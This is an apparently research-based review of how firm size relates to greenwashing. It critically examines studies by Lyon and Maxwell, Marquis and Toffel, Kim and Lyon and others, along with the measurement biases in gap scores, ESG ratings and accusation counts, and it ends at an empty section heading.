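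A large company can probably afford an environmental management system more easily than a small one can, which would support the claim that large firms are more candid. But Lyon and Maxwell point out that a firm in their model has no reason to install one, since better information would stop it from pleading ignorance. They cite a study by Delmas in which many American firms decided against ISO 14001 certification because they wanted to limit outsiders' access to information about their environmental performance.

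### Large firms in the model

The model considers one firm at a time and does not include firm size. As with the simpler condition G > pL, visibility could raise both the reward for looking green and the expected penalty, so it makes a firm more honest only if it raises the expected penalty more than the reward.

Lyon and Maxwell assume that the activist investigates every report that contains a lone success. Real campaigners choose their targets, and if they prefer famous firms, α is higher for those firms. This is a plausible addition to the model, but it is the point in dispute, so the model isn't evidence for it.

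Managers in Lyon and Maxwell's model can't lie, so it doesn't cover outright falsehoods such as Volkswagen's. It also leaves out advertising that relies on images, such as BP's green flower logo, which contains no fact for an auditor to check. Finally, the model treats the firm's environmental projects as fixed, so it doesn't show whether a firm under pressure would improve its record instead of changing its reports.

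Lyon and Maxwell cite as evidence the aftermath of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* accident, in which the tanker spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Patten found that major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports. Exxon had to describe the accident to its shareholders, but other oil companies expanded their coverage too. Lyon and Maxwell interpret this as risky firms becoming more open under closer scrutiny. The companies might equally have been trying to repair the industry's image, which would fit the theory that visible firms need more approval. Because Patten measured space, the finding doesn't show whether the companies included their bad results.

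Lyon and Maxwell also cite Reid and Toffel, who studied CDP's climate questionnaire and found that shareholder resolutions increased disclosure more in environmentally sensitive industries, such as oil and electricity, than in others. This is closer to a test of the model, because the firms under pressure were likely to have bad news. But Stanny found that companies could respond to the same questionnaire without revealing how much they emitted.

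Lyon once thought that greenwashing would decline, and its recent growth surprised him, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. He thinks the media have become more interested in greenwashing because there is more of it. This growth is consistent with the model if the reward for looking green rose faster than the expected penalty, but it is a reason not to assume that more attention will reduce greenwashing.

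### A measure of selective disclosure

A firm with a poor environmental record has more to hide than a firm with a good one, but it also attracts more attention from regulators and campaigners, so it could disclose either more or less selectively. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, expected the attention to matter more and lead to less selective disclosure. They tested this on 15,037 annual observations of 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, using data from 2004 to 2007.

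The researchers bought their data from Trucost, a company that estimates the environmental damage businesses cause. Trucost first lists the environmental indicators relevant to a company's industries, such as its emissions of carbon dioxide or its use of water. It then records which of these indicators the company has published. Only a numerical figure for the company's worldwide operations counts. The selective disclosure score is

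score = (relevant indicators disclosed / all relevant indicators) − (damage from disclosed indicators / total damage)

Trucost measures damage in dollars by multiplying each quantity by an estimate of its cost to society. For greenhouse gases it used $31 per tonne.

The researchers' working paper illustrates the score with a hypothetical railway company. The company publishes figures for 22 of its 27 relevant indicators, or 81%, but those 22 account for only 51% of the environmental damage it causes. The other 49% comes from the five indicators it leaves out, which might include ammonia and methane. Its score is the difference, 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A reader who counted the published figures would think the company very open, even though the company leaves out nearly half of the damage.

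Scores can range from almost −1 to almost 1. A negative score means that a firm's published figures cover a larger share of its damage than of its indicators. A steelmaker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions would have a negative score, because that one indicator out of many accounts for most of its damage. A firm can therefore have a negative score without being open about everything.

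A company that publishes no figures scores zero, and so does one that publishes all of them. This complicates using the score to test the audit model, which predicts that the threat of exposure makes some firms more candid and others silent. The researchers repeated their analysis without the companies that disclosed nothing and got nearly identical results, so silent firms don't account for the main findings. The score also doesn't cover slogans, advertisements or promises, so a company with a low score could still run a misleading advertising campaign.

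### Results for 4,750 companies

The coefficients below come from Marquis and Toffel's working paper, which has the same title as the later article, *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*. The article's abstract gives the same numbers of firms and countries, the same years and the same main finding, but other details may differ. *Environmental disclosure*, a summary by Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) for a London School of Economics blog, gives 46 countries and the years 2005 to 2008. It also reports a result for polluting firms with foreign listings that isn't in the working paper.

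Each coefficient estimates how much the score changes when one factor changes and the others stay the same. Marquis and Toffel reversed the sign of environmental damage to get "environmental performance", which has a coefficient of 0.101. The table restores the original sign, so a higher value means more damage.

| Factor | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage (one standard deviation more) | −0.101 | 0.009 |
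| Listing on a foreign stock exchange | −0.027 | 0.004 |
| Environmental groups per million people (one standard deviation more) | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Log of sales | −0.005 | 0.005 |
| High reputation | −0.013 | 0.008 |

Companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively. The difference of 0.101 is large, given that the score's standard deviation across the sample is 0.23. Marquis and Toffel attribute it to scrutiny, but they didn't observe anyone checking a company's figures. Heavy polluters may also publish their most damaging emissions because a regulator requires it or because investors in their industry ask for those figures. The analysis accounts for a company's industry and whether its home country had ratified the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

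To measure scrutiny more directly, Marquis and Toffel counted the environmental groups in each company's home country. The number of groups made no detectable difference to the average company's score, but it did affect polluters' scores. In a country with an average number of groups per person, one standard deviation more environmental damage lowered the score by 0.103. In a country with one standard deviation more groups, it lowered the score by 0.119. The difference of 0.016 is statistically significant (standard error 0.007). The same pattern appeared in countries with stronger civil liberties and political rights, where the difference was 0.012.

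These interactions are the study's best evidence that scrutiny matters, because a simple desire to publish important figures wouldn't obviously depend on the number of campaigners nearby. But they are small. One standard deviation more groups lowers the predicted score by only about 0.014 for a company whose damage is one standard deviation above average, and raises it by about 0.018 for a company one standard deviation below. More campaigners seem to have changed how clean and dirty firms differ, without making firms in general more candid.

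A foreign stock market listing was associated with a selective disclosure score 0.027 lower. Marquis and Toffel suggest that foreign exchanges have stricter rules on financial reporting and that managers become more open about environmental figures as a result. They write that unlisted firms engaged in selective disclosure "nearly twice as much" as firms with a foreign listing. That claim compares an average predicted score of −0.051 for unlisted firms with −0.106 for firms with a foreign listing. Both are negative, so in both groups the published figures covered a larger share of the damage than of the indicators. The ratio of the two scores doesn't show how much more one group greenwashed, because zero on this scale doesn't mean an absence of disclosure or of deception. The difference between the averages is 0.055, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is twice the coefficient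 of 0.027, although the two should match in a model of this kind, so the smaller figure is safer to use.

### What the study shows about size

At first sight, the results offer little support for the view that large firms greenwash less. The coefficient for sales is no bigger than its standard error. The coefficient for high reputation is also not statistically significant in the main model. This variable records whether a company or its subsidiary appeared on any of 116 lists such as *Fortune*'s "100 Best Companies to Work For". Both coefficients are slightly negative, which is consistent with this view, and neither supports the opposite view that large or admired companies disclose more selectively.

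Before any adjustment for other factors, the correlation between log sales and the selective disclosure score is −0.24, so larger companies did disclose less selectively. The relationship almost disappears once the analysis includes environmental damage and the other factors. This could mean that size never mattered, or that it worked through one of those factors.

Environmental damage is the most likely candidate. Marquis and Toffel measured a company's total damage in dollars, not its damage per dollar of sales. A large company with clean factories can therefore count as a worse performer than a small company with dirty ones. Log sales and environmental performance had a correlation of −0.45, so companies with higher sales tended to do more damage.

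Trucost's method of estimating the damage makes the link even closer. According to the working paper, Trucost multiplied a company's revenue in each line of business by typical emissions and resource use per dollar in that line. Two steelmakers with the same revenue would receive the same estimate even if one had much cleaner furnaces. Because the regression also adjusts for each company's broad industry, much of the remaining variation in damage must come from revenue, and the rest from differences between lines of business within an industry. "Poor environmental performance" in this study is better understood as being a large company in a polluting business.

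By a rough calculation, the damage variable could contain most of the effect of size. If one company has ten times the sales of another and does the same damage per dollar of sales, its total damage is also ten times as large. If the study used natural logarithms, its coefficients predict a score about 0.12 lower for the larger company, with about 0.11 of the difference coming from damage and only 0.01 from sales. The total difference is roughly half a standard deviation, so a study that used sales without damage might well have reported that size restrains selective disclosure.

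If the larger company does no more total damage than the smaller one, its predicted score is only about 0.01 lower, and given the standard error, a difference of more than about 0.03 is unlikely. Size alone seems to have had little effect. The companies that disclosed less selectively were large ones that did a lot of environmental damage, which gave outsiders a reason to examine them.

The sample limits what the study can show about small firms. All the companies belonged to major stock indices, and their average sales, calculated on a logarithmic scale, were around $1.6 billion. The study therefore compares large companies with very large ones, and its results don't show how either group compares with a family business that publishes no environmental figures.

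Marquis and Toffel addressed size more directly in an earlier version of the same research, a 2012 paper covering 4,484 companies in 38 countries. They separated "generic visibility", measured by sales, from visibility in a particular domain, measured by environmental damage. Banks are typically large but do relatively little direct environmental damage, so they are high on the first measure and low on the second. Metal mining companies are the reverse, and oil refiners are high on both.

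In that version, Marquis and Toffel found that environmental damage deterred selective disclosure more than sales did. Sales deterred it only where civil society could scrutinise companies, which they judged by a country's environmental groups, civil liberties and connections to the rest of the world. This fits the distinction between being noticed and being checked. It could also explain why sales have almost no effect on average, since an effect in some countries would be diluted by its absence in others.

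The 2012 result is weaker evidence than the finding about damage. It appeared in a discussion paper that had not undergone formal review, and the later working paper kept sales only as a control variable. Its measures of scrutiny describe whole countries, so a bank that campaigners ignore gets the same value as an oil refiner in the same country that they investigate every year.

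## The case that it depends on which audience the firm fears

Kim and Lyon, whose earlier study compared utilities' claims with their emissions, argue that some audiences penalise a firm for looking green, and that a firm that depends on such an audience may understate its record. Both sides of the dispute assume instead that a firm gains from looking green, and they disagree about whether the fear of exposure outweighs the gain. If Kim and Lyon are right, visibility has no consistent effect on greenwashing, because the effect depends on whose opinion matters most to the firm.

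### Audiences that want different things

Officials who issue permits tend to favour firms that have volunteered to cut pollution, but shareholders may see the same cuts as a waste of their money. In a study cited by Kim and Lyon, Jacobs and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 0.95% after companies announced voluntary emissions reductions and 0.26% after they won environmental awards from non-governmental bodies. Some customers will pay more for a green product, while others expect it to work badly, as the first compact fluorescent light bulbs did. Campaigners may welcome a real improvement but attack a firm that exaggerates one.

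Suppose looking green earns a utility 10 points with regulators and loses it 10 with shareholders. If regulators have 70% of the influence over the utility's prospects and shareholders have 30%, its net gain from looking green is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. For a second utility with the opposite proportions, the net gain is −4. If greater visibility doubles every audience's reaction, these figures become 8 and −8, so the same rise in visibility pushes the first utility towards greenwashing and the second towards brownwashing.

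### Utilities that exaggerated and utilities that understated

Kim and Lyon tested this idea in a 2015 study of 54 investor-owned American electric utilities, with 396 annual observations from 1995 to 2003. All of the utilities reported emissions reductions to the Department of Energy's registry, whose loose rules let them choose what to count. Kim and Lyon estimated each utility's actual emissions from the fuel it burned. Utilities had to report their fuel use to a federal regulator on a form that a company officer signed and an independent accountant certified. No utility could yet capture carbon economically, so the carbon in the fuel gave a good estimate of the carbon emitted.

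If R is the reduction that a utility reported and A is the actual reduction, the misstatement is

(R − A) / R

A utility that reports a reduction of 100,000 tonnes when its emissions fell by 60,000 has a misstatement of 40%, which counts as greenwashing. If its emissions fell by 130,000 tonnes, the misstatement is −30%, which counts as brownwashing. If its emissions rose by 50,000 tonnes, the actual reduction is negative and the misstatement is 150%.

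Many of the reports were fairly accurate, but others contained large exaggerations or understatements, and the standard deviation of the misstatements was 54 percentage points. The median misstatement was 5.5%, and the average was only 2.5% because the large errors in each direction nearly cancelled out.

The measure can't show what managers intended. A utility could honestly report the reductions from one project to the registry, while the calculation of actual emissions covers all the fossil fuel it burned. If a mild winter reduced demand for electricity, its total emissions could fall by more than the project saved, and it would seem to be brownwashing.

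### Growth, deregulation and profits

Kim and Lyon expected growing utilities to exaggerate, because they need more permits, and expected utilities in deregulated states to understate. Under traditional regulation, the government guaranteed a utility a fair return on its investments, so shareholders had little reason to worry about the cost of environmental projects. Deregulation removed that guarantee. Twenty-two of the 54 utilities operated in at least one state that deregulated.

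The table gives estimates from their simplest model. Positive numbers mean more exaggeration and negative numbers mean more understatement.

| Change | Effect on misstatement (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Output grows by 10 percentage points more | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| State deregulates | −13.4 | 6.5 |
| Revenue rises by $1 billion | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| One more Sierra Club member per 1,000 residents | 6.6 | 4.5 |

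Growth and deregulation had the expected effects. In deregulated states, utilities also understated more when their profits were low. A $1 billion fall in net income went with 15.7 percentage points more understatement, but that would be an enormous fall for these firms, which averaged $166 million. A one-standard-deviation fall ($288 million) corresponds to about 4.5 points.

Growth could widen the gap between reported and actual reductions even if managers did nothing to mislead anyone, because rising demand adds emissions that a report on a single project leaves out. The analysis adjusts for the percentage change in each utility's emissions, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this effect.

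The results for scrutiny are harder to explain this way. Kim and Lyon write that a one percent increase in growth leads to 63.2% more greenwashing in a state with no Sierra Club members, but only 22.6% more in a state with the average membership of 1.7 per thousand residents. Their summary statistics suggest that they recorded growth as a fraction, in which case one percentage point of growth adds about 0.63 points of exaggeration with no members and 0.23 points with average membership. Either way, the effect is nearly two thirds smaller with average membership. It is also smaller in states that take more enforcement action against polluters and in states whose members of Congress vote for environmental laws more often. Utilities in such states may still have met growing demand with cleaner fuels, so that growth raised their emissions less.

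Scrutiny also seems to have reduced understatement, but this result is weaker. In deregulated states, a $1 billion fall in net income is estimated to produce 188.1 points of understatement with no Sierra Club members and 133.4 points with average membership. Both figures are many times larger than the 15.7 points in the model without this interaction, which suggests that the data can't separate the two influences well.

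### How opposite errors hide the effect of scrutiny

Sierra Club membership, enforcement and congressional voting each had no statistically significant effect on misstatement by themselves. Kim and Lyon expected this because, if scrutiny makes firms more accurate, it lowers the scores of firms that exaggerate and raises the scores of those that understate, and these changes can offset each other.

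| | Little scrutiny | Close scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Growing utility | 20 | 10 |
| Utility under pressure from shareholders | −20 | −10 |
| Average misstatement | 0 | 0 |
| Average error, ignoring direction | 20 | 10 |

Scrutiny halves both errors in this example, but the average misstatement is zero in both columns. A researcher who treated every firm as a potential greenwasher in a regression would compare the averages and conclude that scrutiny does nothing. To detect the effect, a researcher must identify in advance which firms are likely to exaggerate or study the size of the error regardless of its direction. A similar problem may explain why Marquis and Toffel found that the number of environmental groups in a country made no difference to the average company, since it had opposite effects on clean and dirty companies.

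### Revenue as a measure of visibility

Kim and Lyon use a utility's revenue to adjust for both size and visibility. The coefficient on revenue is positive in all 13 versions of their analysis, so utilities with rising revenue tended to exaggerate slightly more. But it is statistically significant in only one version, and only at the lenient 10% level. In the simplest version, the true effect of an extra $1 billion in revenue could plausibly be anything from a small decrease in exaggeration to an increase of about 5 points.

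These estimates compare each utility with itself in other years, so they show whether a utility exaggerated more as its revenue grew, but not whether large utilities exaggerated more than small ones. The raw correlation between revenue and misstatement, which also reflects differences between utilities, is only 0.06.

Utilities exaggerated more when they operated in more states but less when they had more subsidiaries, though both are also signs of a large organisation. Participants in the registry tended to be large, so the study provides little evidence about small utilities.

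### Early and late volunteers

From 1995, American utilities could also join Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The Department of Energy and the industry's trade associations set it up, and the industry hoped it would show that new laws were unnecessary. Each utility chose its own commitments for 2000, faced no penalty for missing them and could leave at any time.

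Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 utilities. Sixty-two joined a voluntary environmental agreement at a public ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. They counted a utility as visible if it was one of its state's four largest sellers of electricity to homes, businesses or industry. Their estimates imply that visibility multiplied a utility's odds of joining early rather than staying out by about 2.8. Visibility made no detectable difference to the choice between joining late and staying out. Early joiners also tended to spend more on regulatory cases and to operate in states with greener members of Congress.

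Participants as a whole did no better than non-participants on carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity. Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that early joiners did better than non-participants, but late joiners did not. They suggest that regulators and campaigners were more likely to check the early joiners, while latecomers could share the credit without doing much. By October 1996, the Department of Energy had announced that participants' commitments amounted to nearly half of the cuts the United States had pledged in 1992, so it would have been hard to notice if a latecomer failed to contribute.

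The paper leaves unclear how much better the early joiners did. It describes a relative decrease of 14.1%, but in its example emissions fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, a decrease of 70%. The analysis also uses each utility's emissions rate in a given year instead of the change in that rate, so some early joiners may have been cleaner from the start.

Sierra Club membership had no detectable effect on which utilities joined Climate Challenge, although it had discouraged them from joining the emissions registry. Another non-profit, the Council on Economic Priorities, put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters partly because the utility had stayed out of Climate Challenge. Campaigners are therefore also a divided audience, because some rewarded membership of a voluntary programme and others distrusted it.

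### Strategic silence

A company may also keep quiet about a real achievement. Carlos and Lewis (2017), in *Strategic Silence*, studied members of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which recognises leaders in sustainability. According to LSE Business Review's *Strategic silence*, they searched the companies' sustainability reports, press releases and regulatory disclosures from 1999 to 2014 for signs that a company had promoted its membership.

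Companies were less likely to publicise their membership when they faced a reputational threat that directly contradicted it. An oil spill, for example, would make publicising an environmental award look hypocritical, while an accounting scandal might not. Carlos and Lewis found evidence that companies were more afraid of looking hypocritical when they had good environmental reputations and when their audience understood and valued the certification. A good reputation may therefore lead companies to stay silent, as Lyon and Maxwell's audit model predicts for firms that investors already trust.

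Lewis thinks campaigners who target large companies may be doing harm, because other companies have less chance to copy environmental practices that large ones keep quiet about. In the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability's *Green hush*, he says such practices "really take off" when prominent companies such as Walmart adopt them.

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026), a working paper, offers a model of this silence. Let x be the share of well-governed firms among those with a given environmental record. Outsiders know x but can't tell which firms are the well-governed ones. A firm chooses how much to communicate, from 0 to 1, and the same number is the chance that outsiders examine it. A well-governed firm satisfies them with probability α, and a badly governed firm with the lower probability αφ. Badly governed firms copy the well-governed ones to avoid standing out.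 If communicating at level δ costs δ²/2, a well-governed firm's best choice is

δ = αx(1 − x)²(1 − φ)² / (m(1 − αm)), where m = x + φ(1 − x)

When α is 0.8 and φ is 0.5, the best level of communication rises from about 0.05 at x = 0.1 to about 0.10 at x = 0.35, then falls below 0.01 at x = 0.9. A firm that outsiders already trust gains little by passing an examination, and even a well-governed firm can fail one.

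The working paper tests the model on 1,512 companies from a global stock index between 2003 and 2022. It scores each company from 0 to 1 on its internal environmental and social measures, such as supplier standards, and on its public communication about these issues. Communication increased with internal measures up to a score of about 0.8 and then declined. The average score was 0.41, so few companies can have been far beyond that point. Adjusting for each company's communication in the previous year moved the turning point to 0.45. When companies were sorted into ten bands, communication declined at the top only after this adjustment, so the evidence for greenhushing depends on the method.

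### Greenhushing and company size

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* also reports that companies with better reputations start to go quiet at lower levels of internal action. However, it counts a company's reputation as high if the company had no recorded controversies that year, and more than half of the observations meet this standard. Some of these companies may have avoided controversy because few people were watching them. The difference was also less significant in comparisons of each company only with itself over time.

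The working paper adjusts for market value but doesn't test whether larger companies go quiet more often. Its companies all come from an index of large listed firms, so it provides little evidence about small businesses. Citing Wickert and colleagues, among others, it attributes small businesses' silence to cost and a lack of expertise, not fear. A survey that found large and small companies equally silent could therefore be recording two different kinds of behaviour.

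Nima Safaei and Gautam Pant provide more direct evidence about prominent companies in a study that Moist (2026) describes for the University of Illinois in *Why media attention on climate action can backfire for clean companies*. They analysed more than 300,000 news articles about American public companies from 2005 to 2017. To measure coverage of climate action, they searched the articles for 338 phrases from the climate plans of 365 cities.

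Low-polluting companies tended to have worse financial results when they received more climate coverage, even if the coverage was favourable. On average, the cost of the goods they sold rose by $25 million a year and other expenses by $14.3 million. Pant argues that attention leads clean companies to speed up environmental projects and examine their suppliers more closely, which costs money before it brings any benefit. High-polluting companies tended to gain from the attention, perhaps because they still had cheap improvements to make.

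The financial damage was greater at more prominent companies, such as members of the S&P 500, and at companies that sell directly to consumers. This gives a prominent clean company a reason to avoid publicity, but Safaei and Pant measured costs and profits, not whether companies did avoid it. The damage was also greater at companies whose favourable coverage exceeded their environmental performance, so exaggeration may also have cost them money.

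### Selling the pollution

A company that faces several demanding audiences can sometimes satisfy them all by selling its dirtiest plants. *Sustainability or Greenwashing?* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) examined 888 sales of polluting American plants between 2000 and 2020. Its index of environmental pressure on a firm combined several sources, including attention from rating agencies, investments by pension funds and local politics. An increase of one standard deviation in the index made a firm 54% more likely to sell a polluting plant, but only 9% to 31% more likely to close a plant or reduce its pollution.

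The buyers faced less pressure than the sellers. They were more likely to be private companies and to have headquarters in Republican counties, and less likely to have a rating agency following them. After a sale, pollution at the sold plants changed no differently from pollution at plants that kept the same owners. The combined pollution of buyers and sellers did not fall.

The sellers nevertheless benefited. Their environmental ratings rose by 160% on average, and their chance of facing an EPA enforcement action fell by about 5 percentage points, from an average of around 7%. Their shareholders also earned higher returns. Many sellers had business relationships with the buyers or formed new ones, so the sellers could keep using a plant's output without owning its emissions.

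Duchin and colleagues interpret these sales as greenwashing, although some sellers may also have had ordinary commercial reasons. Most of the patterns appeared only in sales of polluting plants, which supports their interpretation. A seller's report of lower emissions is true of its own plants, so comparing its claims with its emissions would reveal no discrepancy. Researchers who compared visible and obscure firms after the sales would also find the visible ones cleaner, even though total pollution had not changed.

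### Whether the view can be tested

An explanation based on which audience a firm fears can account for almost any result after the fact. A researcher can say that a famous firm feared its regulators if it exaggerated, or its shareholders if it understated. In *Brownwashing*, a University of Michigan press release about the utilities study, Lyon recalled that "it took us a while to figure out a sensible explanation" for the data. The explanation may still be right, but the data that suggested it can't also provide an independent test.

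Kim and Lyon tried to rule out an alternative explanation. They reasoned that a utility's own growth should matter, because it leads to more permit applications, but that growth relative to other utilities should not. Five of their eight measures of relative growth were statistically insignificant. But they ran this check in a version of the analysis where a utility's own growth was insignificant too. Its coefficient was 23.0, and the coefficient for growth relative to the industry median was 23.2, so the check doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

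Findings also differ on how scrutiny affects firms that understate their environmental performance. In Kim and Lyon's account, scrutiny makes such firms more accurate, while Carlos and Lewis found that the risk of looking hypocritical made companies quieter. Both could be true, because Kim and Lyon's 2015 study of utilities includes only firms that had chosen to report. Scrutiny may have made those utilities more accurate while keeping others out of the registry. If so, the study would overstate how much scrutiny improves the public record.

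Researchers must also establish what each audience wants before they look at a firm's claims. If they can decide afterwards whether investors wanted more or less environmental action, no result could count against the view. Kim and Lyon assumed that shareholders dislike environmental spending, which fits the share price studies they cite. But Duchin and colleagues found that companies talked more about their environmental improvements in conference calls with investors after selling a polluting plant. Those managers evidently thought investors would be pleased.

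A fair test would compare equally visible firms that face a similar chance of exposure but depend on audiences with known and opposite preferences. If the view is right, firms that depend on environmentally minded regulators will exaggerate their environmental records, and firms that depend on cost-conscious shareholders will understate them. A firm will also switch from one to the other if its main audience changes, as when a state deregulates its electricity market. The view would be wrong if firms misstated their records in the same direction and to the same extent whichever audience they depended on.

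## Whether the link with size comes from the way greenwashing is measured

A firm's size affects how much it publishes, how rating agencies judge it and how many people watch it, and researchers use all of these to measure greenwashing. A study could therefore find that large firms greenwash more than small ones, or less, even if the two groups were equally honest.

### How size affects a gap score

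Suppose that being large adds a points to a firm's disclosure score and b points to its performance score, for reasons that have nothing to do with its conduct. Its gap score, which is disclosure minus performance, then changes by

a − b

The firm looks more like a greenwasher if a is larger, and more like a brownwasher if b is larger.

Two hypothetical paper companies, one with a single mill and one with forty, release the same amount of pollution per tonne of paper and describe it equally honestly. The small company has average scores for disclosure and performance. The large one has a sustainability department that answers every questionnaire, which raises its disclosure score by 0.8 standard deviations. Its performance score depends on the rating agency. An agency that looks only at pollution per tonne gives both companies the same score. An agency that gives credit for written policies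 and targets scores the large company 1.1 standard deviations higher, because its staff have written more of them.

| Company and type of rating | Disclosure | Performance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company, either rating | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large company, rating based on pollution | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Large company, rating based on policies | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.3 |

Large companies would appear to greenwash more than small ones if researchers used the pollution ratings, but less if they used the policy ratings.

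The units of the scores can have a similar effect. A large firm might be half a standard deviation above average on both disclosure and performance, which gives it a standardised gap of zero. But if the standard deviation is 12 points for disclosure and 20 for performance, the firm is 6 points above average on disclosure and 10 on performance. If the researcher subtracts the raw performance score from the raw disclosure score, the firm's gap is therefore 4 points below the average firm's.

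Gap scores can also give odd results for whole countries. Yu, Luu and Chen (2020) used their widely used version of the score in *Greenwashing in environmental, social and governance disclosures* and found that Japanese and South Korean companies disclosed a lot but scored poorly on performance, especially for governance, where Japan averaged 11 out of 100 and South Korea 13, compared with 51 for the whole sample. The governance score reflects whether a company's systems make its managers serve its long-term shareholders. A Japanese manufacturer could therefore count as a greenwasher because of its governance, even if everything it says about its emissions is accurate.

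### Why ratings rise with firm size

*Mitigating Climate Change Through Green Investments*, by the doctoral researcher Joseph Huang for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, provides some evidence on whether the link with size comes from the way greenwashing is measured. Huang examined the environmental scores that the rating agency S&P Global gave to American listed companies between 2013 and 2023. Larger companies scored higher than smaller ones in the same industry with similar emissions per dollar of revenue. Size explained about 30% of the variation in scores, while emissions per dollar had no consistent relationship with them. The larger companies in these comparisons generally had higher total emissions, since a company with ten times the revenue and the same emissions per dollar emits ten times as much.

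A company's score rose by about 7 points for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of its capital. Huang describes this as the effect of 1% more capital, but if he used natural logarithms, one unit means about 2.7 times as much capital. An extra 1% would then add only 0.07 points, and doubling a company's capital would add about 5. This is still a large effect, because the middle half of companies had scores within about 15 points of each other in any given year. If the scores followed a bell curve, 5 points would be about 0.4 standard deviations. In a gap score that used these ratings to measure performance, a company with twice the capital would look less like a greenwasher unless its disclosure score rose by as much.

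Huang also found that shrinking companies had higher scores than others of the same size, and he suggests that companies in decline find it easier to exaggerate small improvements. A simpler explanation is that ratings take time to catch up. In his regressions, the score rises by about 7 points per unit of current size and falls by 6 to 9 points per unit of growth since the previous year. If S is the logarithm of size and the second figure is also 7, then

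7 × S(this year) − 7 × (S(this year) − S(last year)) = 7 × S(last year)

On these figures, the score depends on the company's size a year ago. A company that has just shrunk would still get a larger company's rating, even if it had exaggerated nothing.

Chinese ESG ratings also rise with firm size. *Do large companies have better environmental performance?* (2026) examined companies listed in mainland China from 2012 to 2021, whose ESG ratings ran from 1 (lowest) to 9. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of assets went with a rating 0.253 higher, so a company with ten times the assets of another would rate about 0.6 higher. The increase was 0.268 for the logarithm of the number of employees and 0.200 for that of revenue, and all three results were significant at the 1% level. Ratings from a different Chinese agency showed the same pattern.

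The Chinese study attributes the higher ratings to better conduct, suggesting that large companies can treat pollution more cheaply per unit, have more money for cleaner technology and face closer supervision from the government and the press. Huang attributes the ratings to large companies' spending on public relations, reporting and consultants. In his data, a high score didn't predict a fall in emissions per dollar of revenue over the next one or two years, so the scores were at least a poor guide to improvement. The Chinese study has no separate measure of emissions, so it can't show whether the larger companies were cleaner or only better documented. It also recommends that rating agencies adjust for firm size for the sake of fairness. If large companies did behave better, this adjustment would hide the difference.

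Not every study finds that ratings rise with size. According to the Chinese study, Gregory (2024) built on earlier work by Drempetic and colleagues and found no significant relationship. The Chinese study objects that Gregory did not adjust for industry or year.

Huang treats environmental scores as part of a company's image, and concludes that large companies are prone to greenwashing because their scores are better than their emissions justify. A researcher who treated the same scores as a measure of conduct, and used them as the performance half of a gap score, would tend to reach the opposite conclusion, because a generous performance score makes the gap smaller.

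### Accusation counts

Studies that count public accusations of greenwashing don't need a performance score, but they can only count cases that somebody noticed and reported. Suppose a large firm and a small firm each make ten misleading claims in a year, and journalists and campaigners report five of the large firm's claims and one of the small firm's. The large firm would appear to greenwash five times as often, although both firms misled the public equally often.

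| Firm | Misleading claims | Share reported | Accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Large firm, equally misleading | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Large firm, more honest | 4 | 50% | 2 |

The more honest large firm makes fewer than half as many misleading claims as the small firm but faces two accusations, while the small firm faces one. The large firm would have to cut its misleading claims to two to face only one accusation. The bias in accusation counts generally makes large firms look worse, whereas the bias in gap scores can go either way.

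Large firms also make more claims of every kind. If a large firm and a small firm each made 10 misleading claims, but the large firm published 1,000 claims in total and the small firm published 50, then 1% of the large firm's claims and 20% of the small firm's would be misleading. A count of accusations per firm would miss this difference even if outsiders caught every misleading claim.

Huang tried to allow for these problems when he counted incidents in RepRisk, a database of critical news. He adjusted for market value, because larger companies may attract more attention, and for the quality of environmental reporting, because companies that publish more give outsiders more to examine. After these adjustments, companies with high environmental scores still had more incidents of misleading communication the following year. For a company that would normally have one such incident a year,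 a score 10 points higher added about 0.1.

Huang takes this as a sign that high scores reflect image management. But market value is an imperfect measure of attention, since journalists can write far more about one company than about another worth the same amount. A high environmental score may itself attract critics, as BP's green advertising did. The adjustment also can't be used to measure how size affects greenwashing. A coefficient for market value in such a regression would combine the effect of size on a company's honesty with the effect of size on the chance of an accusation, and the incident data provide no way to separate the two.

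One way to avoid this bias is to check claims without waiting for a complaint. In a sweep like the Australian regulator's review of 247 businesses, officials can apply the same test to every business they select. If they chose large and small businesses at random and spent the same amount of time on each, different results for the two groups would be much better evidence that their conduct differs.

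### Comparisons with physical quantities

Studies that compare claims with measured emissions don't rely on rating agencies or journalists, but they can still create a link with size if they use absolute quantities. Suppose a small firm cuts its emissions by 10,000 tonnes, a large one cuts its by 1 million, and each exaggerates its reduction by 10%. The small firm's exaggeration is 1,000 tonnes and the large firm's is 100,000. Kim and Lyon avoided this problem by dividing each utility's misstatement by the reduction it had reported.

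Huang's work on the consistency of reported emissions shows how easily company size can affect a measure. He found that larger companies' figures varied more over time and interpreted this as a possible sign that they had changed how they reported. One of his two measures was the variance of a company's reported emissions. Variance averages squared differences, so if one company's emissions are ten times another's and fluctuate by the same percentage, their variance is a hundred times as large. His other measure used emissions per dollar of revenue, which removes most of this effect. Even so, a company that buys and sells factories may have more variable figures than one with a single stable business, even if its reporting methods haven't changed.

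### The size coefficients in three studies

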